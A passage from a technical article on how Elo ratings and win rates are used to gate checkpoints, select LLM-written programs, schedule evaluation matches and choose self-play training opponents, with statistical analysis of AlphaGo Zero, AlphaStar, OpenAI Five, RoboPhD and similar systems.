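4. If the new checkpoint wins more than 55% of them, it becomes the best checkpoint and generates the next games. If not, the old one carries on.

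A 55% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 35 Elo points. DeepMind asked for more than 50% to avoid selecting on noise. Over 400 games between equal players, the standard error of the win rate is 2.5 percentage points, so the bar is two standard errors above an even score. A checkpoint's chance of passing depends on its true strength:

| True win rate against the best checkpoint | Elo lead | Chance of passing |
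|---|---|---|
| 48% | −14 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 0 | 2% |
| 52% | 14 | 11% |
| 55% | 35 | 48% |
| 60% | 70 | 98% |

The gate almost never admits a weaker checkpoint, but it rejects most small improvements. These rejections do less harm than they seem to, because AlphaGo Zero kept training the newest network whether or not it had passed, so small gains could add up until a later checkpoint passed. Until then, the training games came from a weaker player than the best one available.

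The number of games a gate uses can depend on the results so far. *Improved Reinforcement Learning with Curriculum* (2019) stops the match as soon as a 95% confidence interval for the win rate lies entirely above or below 50%. If the interval narrows to less than 10 percentage points wide before that happens, the old checkpoint stays. Evenly matched players reach that width after about 400 games, while a lopsided match ends much sooner. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't give exactly 95% confidence. Checking the interval repeatedly makes it more likely to fall entirely on one side of 50% by chance.

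In AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero that also learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess), a new network did not have to pass a test before replacing the old one. The developers used Elo ratings to track progress, but not to choose which version to keep. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a single network that training continually updates, with the latest version always generating the games. *Accelerating and Improving AlphaZero Using Population Based Training* (2020) lists this among the few differences between the two programs. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) describes a later setup in which the network that generates games changes every 1,000 training steps, whatever its results.

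AlphaZero, which had no gate, won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. Strong play therefore doesn't require a gate, but the result is weak evidence about whether gates help, because the standard error over 100 games is about 5 percentage points and the two programs differed in other ways. For example, only AlphaGo Zero used the symmetries of the Go board to get extra training data. A gate may matter little partly because a weak checkpoint does limited damage if another soon replaces it. With AlphaGo Zero's settings, one batch of 25,000 games was only 5% of the games the network was learning from.

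### How many games a comparison takes

For two agents of similar strength, an Elo gap of $\Delta$ points moves the stronger agent's win rate about $\Delta/695$ above one half. The standard error of a win rate over $n$ decisive games is about $1/(2\sqrt n)$. The gap equals two standard errors when

$$n\approx\left(\frac{695}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

| Elo gap | Decisive games needed |
|---|---|
| 100 | 50 |
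| 50 | 190 |
| 35 | 400 |
| 20 | 1,200 |
| 10 | 4,800 |

Halving the gap quadruples the number of games needed. With 1,200 games, an agent that is truly 20 points better has only a 50% chance of showing a lead of at least two standard errors, but it will finish ahead about 98% of the time. A developer who just has to pick one of the two agents therefore needs fewer games than one who wants to show that the pick is better.

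Choosing the highest-rated of many checkpoints introduces an upward bias in its rating, because that checkpoint was usually lucky as well as good. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally strong and each rating has a standard error of 15 points, which takes about 540 games per checkpoint against equally strong opponents with known ratings. The largest of 20 independent normal errors averages 1.87 standard errors, so the top checkpoint will look about $1.87\times15=28$ points stronger than it is, on average. With 100 checkpoints, the average overestimate is 38 points.

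Picking the luckiest of 20 equal checkpoints is harmless unless the developer concludes from its rating that training has gained 28 points. If the checkpoints' true strengths also have a standard deviation of 15 points, the top-rated one will appear about 40 points better than average, but only half of that lead will be real.

Playing more games per checkpoint reduces this bias, but the simplest remedy is to play the chosen checkpoint again and rate it only on the new games, since including the old ones would keep some of the lucky results that led to its selection. Li and colleagues do this with a confirmation tournament before accepting a new champion.

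### Passing every gate and still losing

A gate like AlphaGo Zero's compares each new checkpoint only with the current best. Here is an invented run in which B replaced A, C replaced B and D replaced C:

| Match | Win rate of the newer checkpoint |
|---|---|
| B against A | 56% |
| C against B | 56% |
| D against C | 56% |
| D against A | 40% |

Checkpoints B, C and D each replaced the one before by winning 56% of their games against it, just above the required 55%. A 56% win rate corresponds to a lead of 42 Elo points. Adding the three leads puts D 126 points above A, which predicts that D will win 67% of their games, but D wins only 40%. This could happen if each checkpoint learned to counter its predecessor's style but lost the ability to handle an older one. Playing more games before each replacement wouldn't help, because the three 56% win rates are correct.

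A long chain of gates can still produce a strong agent. AlphaGo Zero, which was trained with gates, beat AlphaGo Master, an earlier program that had learned partly from human games, by 89 games to 11. To detect cycling, a developer can keep some old checkpoints and test each new one against them as well. Averaging these results can hide a weakness, since a checkpoint that wins 80% of its games against each of four old opponents and loses every game to a fifth still averages 64%.

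### Population-based training with Elo as fitness

Liu and colleagues adapted the population-based training that Jaderberg and colleagues used for Capture the Flag to their simulated soccer game, with Elo as the fitness. Their procedure for a population of 32 agents is:

1. Four agents, drawn uniformly at random, play a match with two on each side. A team's rating is the average of its members' ratings. The result changes the ratings by Elo's rule with $K=0.1$.
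2. An agent first becomes eligible for replacement after learning from 2 billion frames (time steps of play), and then again after every further 400 million.
3. The algorithm compares an eligible agent with another one, chosen at random from those that have learned from at least 400 million frames since they were last replaced.
4. If the ratings give the eligible agent an expected win rate below 0.47, which means that it is at least 21 points behind, it receives a copy of the other agent's network.
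5. For each training setting, such as the learning rate, the agent has a 50% chance of taking over the other agent's value. Each setting then has a 10% chance of a random change.
6. The new copy doesn't learn at first, while its store of recent experience refills. A further waiting period must pass before the algorithm can replace it or copy it.

Liu and colleagues chose such a small $K$ because single match results were so random. If an agent's strength stayed constant and the other agents' ratings were correct, its rating would fluctuate by about 4 points, far less than the 21-point gap that triggers a replacement. With $K=32$, it would fluctuate by about 75 points, and two equally strong agents would usually be more than 21 points apart by chance.

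But a small $K$ also makes the ratings slow to change. An error in an agent's rating takes about 9,600 matches to halve, so the rating partly reflects how the agent played thousands of matches ago. When one agent is copied over another, the published pseudocode copies the network and the settings but doesn't change the rating. If the actual program worked the same way, the new copy kept the replaced agent's low rating until enough matches had corrected it. The waiting periods give the ratings time to catch up, although Liu and colleagues say they used them to limit how often agents are replaced and to keep the population diverse.

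The random choice in step 3 also protects diversity. An agent that is at least 21 points below half of the possible parents has a 50% chance of replacement at each check, and its replacement is a copy of one of those agents, not necessarily of the top one. A single successful agent therefore takes longer to fill the population with its copies. (A later section explains how near-identical agents distort ratings.)

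A gate like AlphaGo Zero's requires the two checkpoints to play each other. Here the expected win rate comes only from the two agents' ratings, which summarise matches with many different teammates and opponents. If the population contains cycles, an agent can overwrite one that would beat it.

To see whether copying helped, Liu and colleagues measured the agents against three fixed teams from earlier training runs. Once replacement began at 2 billion frames, performance rose quickly compared with a population trained without replacement. This is better evidence than rising ratings within the population, because the three teams weren't learning. However, the agents' order against these teams did not fully match their order in a tournament among themselves.

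### RoboPhD

Developers now also use Elo to select programs that language models write. Borthwick, Ash and Galczak (2026), in *RoboPhD*, present a system that starts from a short program for some task and has a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, write successive improvements. The programs don't play one another. They attempt the same problems, and the one that scores higher counts as the winner. Each round has these steps:

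1. Three programs attempt 20 problems, drawn at random from the training set.
2. Each of the three pairs counts as one game, and the results update the Elo ratings with $K=32$. Every program starts at 1500.
3. The program with the highest score in the round stays for the next one. The system breaks ties at random.
4. The language model studies a report on which programs failed at which problems and writes a new program. It tests this program on problems from an earlier round and revises it.
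5. The third place goes to one of the two highest-rated programs other than the round's winner, chosen at random.

If a new program gives exactly the same answers as a competitor, it loses 200 rating points, which in effect removes it. After 1,500 evaluations, or about 21 rounds, the system returns the highest-rated program.

Elo therefore has a smaller role than "Elo tournament" suggests. The winner of a round keeps its place because of its score on 20 problems, whatever its rating. Ratings determine one of the three places and the final choice. They also favor older programs. A program written for the last round takes part in only two comparisons, and beating two rivals rated 1600 would raise its rating to about 1540, still below both of theirs.

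Such short rounds are meant to save evaluations for trying new programs. RoboPhD has no validation set, whereas two rival systems, GEPA and Autoresearch, set aside problems for checking candidates. When Borthwick and colleagues cut this validation set from 200 problems to 100, the final test score improved in all eight comparisons.

RoboPhD's rankings are noisy. The researchers simulated three programs that solve 70%, 69% and 68% of problems, and they report that the best one comes first in 45.0% of 20-problem rounds, compared with 33.3% for a random choice. But the 45.0% counts every tie for first place as a success. RoboPhD breaks ties at random, which lowers the best program's share of wins to about 37%.

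The researchers also simulated 600 problems divided into rounds in different ways:

| Rounds | Problems per round | Best program comes first outright in a round | Best program has the highest Elo at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 36.4% | 52.2% |
| 20 | 30 | 32.7% | 49.5% |
| 30 | 20 | 30.5% | 47.0% |
| 60 | 10 | 26.7% | 43.7% |

Elo combines weak evidence from many rounds, and its rankings are more accurate when rounds are longer. Adding up each program's correct answers over all 600 problems would identify the best program more often than Elo does, about 56% of the time. Elo does worse because it ignores the size of each win and because $K=32$ gives the latest rounds too much weight. Totals are harder to compare in a real run, where programs join at different times and face different problems, but averages over random samples of problems would still be a serious alternative.

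Borthwick and colleagues tested the final programs on problems that had played no part in selection. They also ran a version without the Elo tournament, in which one champion faces one challenger on 20 problems and the winner stays:

| | Starting program | Elo tournament | Champion against challenger | GEPA | Autoresearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI) | 27.8% | 65.8% | 67.0% | 58.5% | 54.2% |
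| Database queries | 52.2% | 64.5% | 62.1% | 60.4% | 60.7% |
| Questions on financial reports | 17.7% | 50.4% | 47.9% | 40.0% | 48.2% |
| Cloud scheduling (cost, lower is better) | 96.5 | 90.7 | 88.7 | 89.3 | 87.6 |

The Elo version beat both rival systems on three of the four tasks. But the version without Elo did better than the Elo version on two tasks and worse on the other two. On the three tasks with percentage scores, the differences between these two versions are all within two standard errors. The experiment is therefore good evidence that RoboPhD works as a whole, but only weak evidence that Elo contributes to its performance. Borthwick and colleagues describe the two versions' results as very close, and suggest that much of RoboPhD's advantage over Autoresearch comes from features other than Elo.

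The champion-against-challenger version makes it very easy for a challenger to replace the champion. If the champion solves 70% of problems and the challenger 68%, the challenger will still solve more problems in a set of 20 about 38% of the time. The method works despite this, which suggests that selection does not have to be reliable when the language model's revisions are usually improvements.

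An earlier version, which Borthwick and Ash (2026) describe in a paper also called *RoboPhD*, wrote programs only for database queries and used 150 questions per round. With that many questions, the standard error of the difference between two scores is about 5 percentage points, rather than about 14, for programs that solve about 70% of questions. After 18 rounds, a 70-line starting program had grown to 1,500 lines and answered 73.67% of a standard test set correctly. The gain over the starting program was 8.9 points with Claude Haiku, a small model, and 2.3 points with the larger Claude Opus 4.5.

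### PolicyEvolve

*PolicyEvolve* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines a gate with Elo ratings. Language models write programs that play Wrestle, a game in which each player controls a ball and tries to push the other player's ball out of a ring. The pool starts with one program that moves at random. The language model writes a new program, tests it against opponents from the pool, analyses the games and revises the code until the program wins more than 60% of its games. The program then joins the pool with a rating of, for example, 1200. Further matches within the pool update the ratings, and the three highest-rated programs serve as examples for writing the next one.

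Testing against a pool should make it harder to forget how to beat old opponents, but the choice of opponents may undo this. The published formula selects opponent $A$ with probability

$$p_A=\frac{e^{R_A}}{\sum_k e^{R_k}}$$

where $R_A$ is its Elo rating. A lead of just 10 points makes an opponent $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely to be selected. Unless the actual program rescales the ratings first, new programs face almost nothing but the top of the pool.

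Lv and colleagues also calculate win rates from only ten matches. If the gate does the same, a program that is equal to its opponents wins seven or more games 17% of the time. Each revision gets another try, so an equal program would pass within five tries about 61% of the time. The paper's formula scores a loss as −1 instead of 0. If the gate uses that score, passing takes nine wins, which an equal program gets only about 1% of the time per try. Lv and colleagues also present a rise in win rate from 0.47 to 0.55 after one revision as a clear improvement. Even if each figure came from 100 matches, the difference would be only about one standard error.

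After 20 rounds of improvement, Lv and colleagues had the whole pool play and found that newer programs had higher ratings. The gate makes this likely, since each program joined only after beating earlier ones. The final program also won every recorded match against four programs from outside the pool, one that moved at random and three that came from simpler ways of prompting a language model. Ten wins out of ten are compatible with a true win rate as low as 74%, but they are still clear evidence that the program is better than those four. How it would do against a strong opponent from outside the pool remains unknown.

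### Choosing which matches to play

When games are expensive, a developer can get more from the same budget by playing fewer lopsided ones. Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, describe how Google's arena for games between language models now does this. For each game, the scheduler sets a target number of matches for every pair of models, counting the two playing orders separately. It regularly fits a Bradley–Terry model to the results so far and calculates its confidence in the order of each pair:

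$$q=\Phi\left(\frac{|d|}{\sqrt V}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the estimated difference in skill and $V$ is the variance of that estimate. The target stays the same until the confidence $q$ exceeds 0.95, then falls to 78% of its original value at $q = 0.98$ and to 48% at $q = 0.99$. If new results lower the confidence, the target rises again.

Across 39 models and ten games, the arena played 147,015 matches instead of the 384,200 that treating all pairs equally would have required. This cut the cost from about $3.8 million to $1.4 million. Pairs within 40 Elo points of each other used 96% of their allowance, while pairs at least 500 points apart used 16%.

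Plomecka and colleagues checked the method on a complete chess tournament of 6,120 games among 18 models. Replaying the scheduler on these results took 1,462 games and found the same top five models every time. Spreading the same number of games evenly found them in 54.5% of runs. Chess was the only game with a full set of real results to check against. The scheduler assumes that one number per model explains the results, so games against other models can raise its confidence about a pair that has played few games. If that pair belongs to a cycle, the scheduler may stop scheduling it before its results show that the ratings are wrong about it.

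A developer who only wants the best checkpoint can run even fewer trials, because the order of the weak ones doesn't matter. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) measures how quickly different methods find the top agents. In each round, a method picks two agents and a task, receives both scores and produces a new ranking. One method, *upper confidence bounds*, favors agents with a high average score so far and gives a bonus to those with few trials. This concentrates the trials on agents that could still turn out to be the best.

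On invented data with eight agents, this method was among the quickest to find the top three. Its average error over 10,000 rounds was 0.003, against 0.009 for Elo with randomly chosen pairs. On real scores from 57 Atari games it did worse than Elo, with an error of 0.242 against 0.033. Averaging scores over all tasks did equally badly there, which suggests that the error came from the averaging rather than the choice of trials. A newer method, Soft Condorcet Optimization, did best on Atari with an error of 0.019, but the test favoured it. Atari has no known true ranking, so Lanctot and colleagues used the one that disagreed least with the rankings in the individual games, and Soft Condorcet Optimization minimises a smoothed version of the same kind of disagreement.

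## Using ratings and win rates to choose training opponents

Google's scheduler chooses matches between models that have finished training, so a poor choice wastes money but doesn't change the models. During training, an agent learns to beat the opponents it meets, so the choice of opponents affects how it plays. Developers need a rule for how often the agent in training, or *learner*, plays each possible opponent.

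### The latest version or all past versions

In the simplest form of self-play, the learner plays only against its latest version. That opponent is always about as strong as the learner, but the learner may cycle through the same strategies because it can forget how to beat an old one without penalty. *Fictitious self-play* picks opponents uniformly at random from all past versions. In a two-player zero-sum game, if each new version is a best response to this uniform mixture, the mixture converges to a Nash equilibrium.

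Sampling past versions evenly wastes games, though. With 100 past versions, the newest gets only 1% of the games, and the learner spends much of its time on opponents it almost always beats. The rules below are meant to protect against forgetting while wasting fewer games.

### Matching by rating

In the Capture the Flag project, the opponents were not past versions but the other agents in the population, all learning at once. For each game, Jaderberg and colleagues picked one agent at random and then drew three others with probability proportional to

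$$\exp\left(-\frac{(\hat p-0.5)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),\qquad \sigma=\tfrac16$$

where $\hat p$ is the first agent's chance of beating the other one according to their Elo ratings. An agent 200 points away gets about 30% of the weight of an equally rated one, and an agent 400 points away gets about 5%. The weight never falls below 1.1%, so the rule doesn't completely exclude anyone. A random split then divided the four agents into two teams, which means that the rule chose teammates as well as opponents. None of the project's comparison runs changed this rule alone, so they don't show how much it helped.

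Huynh, Cao and Wu (2024), in *Multi-Agent Training for Pommerman*, favoured stronger opponents instead. In Pommerman, two teams of two try to eliminate each other with bombs. The pool had five learning agents and three scripted bots, which the researchers kept so that the learners would not forget basic skills. Opponent $j$ plays the learner with probability

$$p_j=\frac{e^{E_j}}{\sum_k e^{E_k}}$$

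where $E_j$ is the opponent's expected score against the learner under Elo's formula. In the researchers' own example, a learner rated 986 faces opponents rated 1020, 1010 and 920, and their probabilities come out at 35.0%, 34.6% and 30.4%.

This preference is very mild because expected scores lie between 0 and 1, so no opponent can be more than $e$, or about 2.7, times as likely to be chosen as another. PolicyEvolve's formula, which puts raw ratings in the exponent, has no such limit. A mild preference probably helps prevent forgetting, since a scripted bot 400 points below the learner still gets about two-thirds as many games as an equally rated opponent. Huynh and colleagues tested their finished agent against entries from past Pommerman competitions, which doesn't separate the effect of the matchmaking from that of the rest of the training.

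### OpenAI Five's quality scores

OpenAI Five played its latest version in 80% of its training games and a past version in the other 20%. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes how OpenAI chose the past versions. Each one has a quality score $q_i$, and its probability $p_i$ is proportional to $e^{q_i}$. Every 10 training iterations, the current agent joins the past versions with a score equal to the highest among them. When the learner beats version $i$, that version's score changes by

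$$q_i\leftarrow q_i-\frac{\eta}{Np_i}$$

where $N$ is the number of past versions and $\eta$ is 0.01. When the learner loses, the score stays the same.

The division by $p_i$ corrects for how often each version plays. Let $x_i$ be the learner's win rate against version $i$. In any one game against a past version, the learner meets version $i$ and beats it with probability $p_ix_i$, so the average change in that version's score is

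$$-p_ix_i\times\frac{\eta}{Np_i}=-\frac{\eta x_i}{N}$$

On average, how fast a past version's score falls depends only on how often the learner beats it. Suppose two past versions start with equal scores, and the learner beats one 90% of the time and the other 50%. After an average of 100 games per past version, the harder opponent is about 1.5 times as likely to be chosen as the easier one. After an average of 1,000 games, it is about 55 times as likely.

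These scores never rise, so the rule responds slowly when the learner forgets how to beat an old version. If an old version's score is 5 points below the rest, it is about 150 times less likely to be chosen than each of the others. Suppose the learner now wins only 20% of its games against that version but still wins 90% against the others. If no new versions are added, the old version's score catches up after a total of about 700 games per past version. OpenAI could run that many games, but a smaller project might not be able to.

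### Prioritized fictitious self-play

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, present AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II. Its main sampling rule, *prioritized fictitious self-play*, uses the learner's win rate against each opponent. Learner $A$ plays opponent $B$ with probability

$$\frac{f(P[A\text{ beats }B])}{\sum_C f(P[A\text{ beats }C])}$$

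where $f$ is a weighting function and the sum runs over all candidate opponents. With $x$ for the learner's win rate, the standard choice is

$$f_{\text{hard}}(x)=(1-x)^p$$

This favours the opponents that beat the learner most often, and a larger exponent $p$ makes the preference sharper. An opponent that the learner always beats gets no games at all. If the learner is much weaker than its opponents, games against the hardest ones can be wasted, so AlphaStar sometimes used a second function:

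$$f_{\text{var}}(x)=x(1-x)$$

This one is largest when the two players are evenly matched. The table compares the rules for a learner that beats three opponents 90%, 50% and 10% of the time. For the two Elo-based rules, it assumes that the ratings predict these win rates correctly.

| Share of games against an opponent beaten | 90% of the time | 50% of the time | 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
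| Even sampling | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Similar Elo (Capture the Flag) | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| Stronger opponents preferred (Pommerman) | 21% | 32% | 47% |
| $(1-x)^2$ | 1% | 23% | 76% |
| $x(1-x)$ | 21% | 58% | 21% |

The difference between even and prioritized sampling grows with the number of opponents. Suppose the learner wins 90% of its games against each of 99 old versions but only 10% against one specialist. Even sampling gives the specialist 1% of the games, so a learner trained to maximise its average result can largely ignore it. Squared weighting gives the specialist 45% of the games. Vinyals and colleagues describe their rule as a smooth approximation to maximising the learner's worst result instead of its average.

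The experiment compared four sampling rules in a simplified setting, with one map, one of StarCraft's three races and less training. Elo ratings came from games against a fixed set of opponents. Forgetting was measured by each learner's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Sampling rule | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious self-play | 1,143 | 69% |
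| Prioritized fictitious self-play | 1,273 | 70% |
| Latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half latest version, half prioritized | 1,540 | 71% |

The bottom two rules are only 21 Elo points apart, so someone choosing by Elo would see little difference between them. Each rating is based on 11,000 games, which makes the gap larger than the sampling error. But Vinyals and colleagues give only one rating per rule, and repeating a training run might change the rating by more than 21 points. The two rules differ much more in forgetting. A learner that played only its latest version usually won less than half of its games against at least one past version, which could not be seen from its Elo rating.

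The table also shows that prioritizing did little to prevent forgetting, since uniform sampling scored 69% and prioritized sampling 70%. Prioritizing did raise the Elo rating by 130 points, presumably because the learner wasted fewer games on weak opponents.

### Exploiters in the AlphaStar league

Past versions of one agent can only play styles that it has already discovered. AlphaStar therefore trained alongside agents whose purpose was to find weaknesses in others. DeepMind called the whole collection a league. It had twelve learning agents, which regularly added frozen copies of themselves, and it produced almost 900 distinct players over 44 days. Vinyals and colleagues used three types of learner:

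- The three *main agents*, one for each race, are the agents that DeepMind later tested against people. They play 35% of their games against the latest main agents and 50% against all past players by the prioritized rule. The other 15% go to past main exploiters and to old main agents that they can no longer beat, or to more self-play if there are none.
- The three *main exploiters* try to beat the current main agents. An exploiter that wins less than 20% of those games can also practise against older main agents, chosen by the $x(1-x)$ weighting. Once it beats all three main agents more than 70% of the time, or runs out of time, a frozen copy joins the league and the exploiter starts again from a network trained to imitate human players.
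- The six *league exploiters* look for strategies that no player in the league can beat. They play all past players by the prioritized rule. A copy joins the league under the same 70% condition, this time against every player, or when time runs out. The exploiter then has a 25% chance of starting again.

A main exploiter can be useful despite a low overall rating. It may have only one strategy, which most of the league can counter, but if that strategy beats a main agent, the main agent can practise against it. Population-based training with Elo as the fitness measure would probably overwrite such an agent. A developer who uses ratings to decide which opponents to keep may therefore discard the ones that reveal the most about the learner.

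In the same simplified setting, the researchers measured what the exploiters added, using both Elo and *relative population performance*. The second measure is the expected result when two leagues play each other and each picks its players by an equilibrium mixture.

| League | Elo of the main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
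| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

Both measures probably overrate the larger leagues somewhat. The opponents used to determine the Elo ratings included 20 league exploiters from the full AlphaStar run, 20 early main agents, and agents trained on 17 particular strategies. Main agents that had trained with league exploiters were therefore partly tested on a familiar kind of opponent. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that adding agents to a population never lowers its score on the second measure, and exploiters give a league more agents to choose from. Still, these effects seem unlikely to explain both a gain of 284 Elo points and a tenfold rise in the second measure.

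In the full training run, the main exploiters did worse over time, while the main agents did better against strategies held out of training. Vinyals and colleagues take both results as signs that the main agents became more robust. The result against held-out strategies is better evidence, because an exploiter that restarts from the same imitation network faces a harder task each time, even if the main agents still have weaknesses.

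Exploiters need enough training to find weaknesses in their opponents. In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the league for a single race, with one main agent and four exploiters. Their system generated games at 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed. The main agent kept improving, but in several attempts it settled within days on one of two early attacks, and the league as a whole used few types of unit. Han and colleagues suspect that the agents explored too little. Their fix included starting some exploiters from networks that imitated particular human strategies, continuing to train old exploiters, and changing the learning method. The final agent won 35 of 36 games against two Master and two Grandmaster players. Because the researchers changed several things, the result doesn't isolate the value of the new exploiters, but the failed attempts show that every sampling rule is limited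 to the opponents that already exist.

### Sampling from an equilibrium

Another family of methods computes a Nash equilibrium of the pool and uses it as the mixture of opponents. Marc Lanctot and his co-authors introduced the general framework, *policy-space response oracles*, in 2017. The version that Balduzzi and colleagues call Nash response repeats four steps:

1. Estimate the win matrix for all agents in the pool.
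2. Compute a Nash equilibrium, which gives each agent a probability.
3. Train a new agent against opponents drawn with those probabilities.
4. Add the new agent to the pool and start again.

If one agent beats all the others, the equilibrium consists of that agent alone, so the method trains the next agent against the best one so far. In a pool that contains only rock and paper, the equilibrium is paper, so the next agent learns to play scissors. Once the pool has all three moves, the equilibrium is the uniform mixture, which no new agent can beat on average.

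Stopping training once a mixture of agents is unbeatable makes sense in rock-paper-scissors itself, but not in a game where agents can play each style well or badly. Suppose the rock style beats the scissors style only 60% of the time, and the other two match-ups are equally close. An equal mixture of the three styles may already be unbeatable, but better-trained agents could win 90% of their favourable match-ups, and so win far more often against an opponent that always plays the same style.

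The *rectified Nash response*, which Balduzzi and colleagues proposed in 2019, deals with this by training each agent in the equilibrium only against agents that it already beats or ties. Rock trains against scissors, paper against rock, and scissors against paper, so each gets better at beating the opponent it already beats. If rock trained against paper instead, it would have to become more like scissors. The other two would change in the same way, and the three styles would become more alike.

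Rectified Nash response reverses AlphaStar's standard weighting, which sends a learner to the opponents that beat it. AlphaStar's developers wanted single agents with few weaknesses, whereas rectified Nash response is meant to produce a population that covers many styles well. A developer who must release one agent still has to choose it from that population. The method can also go wrong when every agent has a special weakness, because it may then produce many specialists, each good at exploiting one opponent.

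Balduzzi and colleagues tested these methods on two games about dividing limited resources. In Colonel Blotto, each player spreads 10 coins over three areas, and whoever places more coins in an area wins it. Differentiable Lotto is a similar game with continuous choices. Rectified Nash response produced the strongest populations in both games. Nash response and even sampling did about equally well, and self-play came last.

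Self-play came last partly because the researchers compared its final agent with whole populations. When they kept all of self-play's past versions as a population, it still came last in Lotto, though by a smaller margin, and in Blotto it slightly beat both even sampling and Nash response. So in Blotto, those two methods' main advantage over self-play was that they kept their old agents.

### What each rule has to estimate

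Training against the latest version or sampling evenly from past versions requires no results at all. The other rules need quite different amounts of data. These are rough counts for a league the size of AlphaStar's, with 900 players and 12 learners:

| Rule | What it needs | Numbers to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Similar Elo, or stronger opponents preferred | One rating per agent | 900 |
| OpenAI Five's quality scores | One score per past version, for each learner | 10,800 |
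| Prioritized fictitious self-play | Each learner's win rate against each player | 10,800 |
| Nash response and rectified Nash response | A win rate for every pair | About 405,000 |

At ShuttleArena's 200 games per pair, filling the full matrix would take about 81 million games. Balduzzi and colleagues left the compute needed to fill the matrix out of their comparison because their populations were small. For a large league, filling it could take more compute than the training.

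Ratings require the least data but leave out the most information. If a learner and two opponents are all rated 1500, a rule based on ratings treats the opponents alike, even if the learner beats one of them 90% of the time and loses to the other 90% of the time. Prioritized sampling would give nearly all the games to the opponent that usually beats the learner. This difference matters in a league with exploiters. In AlphaStar's league, Vinyals and colleagues counted about three million cycles that included at least one exploiter.

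### The loop between sampling and rating

Zhang and colleagues describe a loop that most self-play methods share. The learner trains against opponents sampled from a pool and then joins the pool. The developer evaluates the pool and uses the results to decide how to sample opponents next. An error in the evaluation can therefore affect which games are played, and those games may not be the ones needed to correct it.

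A previous section gave the condition under which fitted Elo ratings stop moving when every pair has played equally often. If agents $i$ and $j$ have played $n_{ij}$ games, the condition becomes

$$\sum_j n_{ij}\,\bar p_{ij}=\sum_j n_{ij}\,\hat p_{ij}$$

where $\bar p_{ij}$ is the actual win rate and $\hat p_{ij}$ the predicted one. Pairs with many games dominate both sums, so the ratings mostly fit the match-ups that the sampling rule chose.

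As an invented example, suppose a learner has the same rating as opponent B and is rated 400 points above opponent C. Elo predicts that it will win 50% of its games against B and 91% against C. It does win half its games against B, but it wins only 40% against C. The Capture the Flag rule gives B about 95% of the games and C about 5%. If the opponents' ratings stay fixed, refitting on these games lowers the learner's rating by only about 18 points, and its predicted win rate against C is still 90%. The rule therefore continues to give C few games. If the learner had played both opponents equally often, its rating would have dropped by about 250 points.

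Rules that use separate win rates avoid this error, but they can stop selecting an opponent too early. Suppose the learner wins its first ten games against an old version. Its estimated win rate is 100%, so $(1-x)^p$ gives that opponent no further games, although the true rate could easily be 80%. Underestimates get corrected, because an opponent that looks harder than it is gets many games, so the errors that last are mostly overestimates. Estimates also go out of date as the learner changes, so an old win rate does not reflect that the learner has since forgotten how to beat an opponent.

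The remedy for outdated win rates is to play some games purely for measurement. AlphaStar's training setup had separate machines for these matches. The matches use computing time without training the learner, so developers with small budgets may be tempted to skip them.

Measuring the learner separately also makes results easier to interpret, because its win rate in training depends on the sampling rule. Against the three opponents in the earlier table, the same learner wins 50% of its games under even sampling and 20% under squared weighting. A win rate that falls during training may only reflect harder opponents.

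In the Pommerman project, the learning agents' Elo ratings rose from 1040 to 1160 during self-play. If all agents had the same K-factor, the winner of each game gained as many points as the loser lost, so the learning agents must have taken the extra points from the three scripted bots. In that case, the rise is evidence that they got better at beating those bots, but not that they got better at beating one another.

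### A 2026 comparison in a fighting game

McDonald, Tsang and Kerr (2026), in *FootsiesGym*, compared prioritized sampling with plain self-play in Footsies, a simple fighting game where attacks, blocks and movement counter one another in cycles. They trained five agents with each of four methods. Two methods were plain self-play with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and differed only in how strongly they encouraged random play. The third, EMAgnet, keeps the agent close to a running average of its own past networks. The fourth used prioritized sampling for 20% of its games, drawing from 16 stored past versions with weights of $(1-x)^{1/2}$, and played the other 80% against the latest version. Separate evaluation games kept the win rates $x$ current.

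Agents trained with prioritized sampling beat those from every other method on average, over 2,400 games per pairing. One of the plain self-play methods otherwise had the same training settings, so comparing the two is a fairly clean test of adding past opponents. The experiment doesn't show whether the *weighting* helped, because it never sampled the 16 past versions evenly. AlphaStar's results suggest that the weighting affects strength more than it affects forgetting, but they come from a very different game.

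McDonald and colleagues also trained new opponents to beat each finished agent. Prioritized sampling held up better than EMAgnet against these opponents, though the differences in win and draw rates were barely statistically significant. Prioritized sampling and plain self-play did not differ significantly in exploitability. EMAgnet beat both plain self-play methods head to head, so a ranking by win rate would have placed it second, even though it lost the most to opponents trained against it. The researchers tuned all four methods only roughly and make no firm claim about which is best.

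The Core War experiments in *Digital Red Queen* suggest that a larger share of past opponents may help more, although the experiments varied the number of opponents, not their weighting.

With all four methods in *FootsiesGym*, agents waited more and more for the opponent to act as training went on, and they became less likely to attack one that stood still. Prioritized sampling didn't prevent this weakness, presumably because few of the stored past versions stood still.

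## Why Elo cannot represent cycles, and how to test for them

In Footsies, attacks, blocks and movement counter one another in cycles. Elo can't represent these cycles because it predicts every result from the difference between two ratings. Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest case. Suppose three agents each always play a different move, and every pair plays equally often. Each agent wins every game against one opponent and loses every game against the other, so its two win rates add up to 1. Fitted Elo ratings have to reproduce that total for each agent, and only equal ratings do. Elo therefore predicts 50% for every game, even though every result is certain. Its logistic loss is 0.693, the same as for guessing, and more data doesn't lower it.

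### The exact condition

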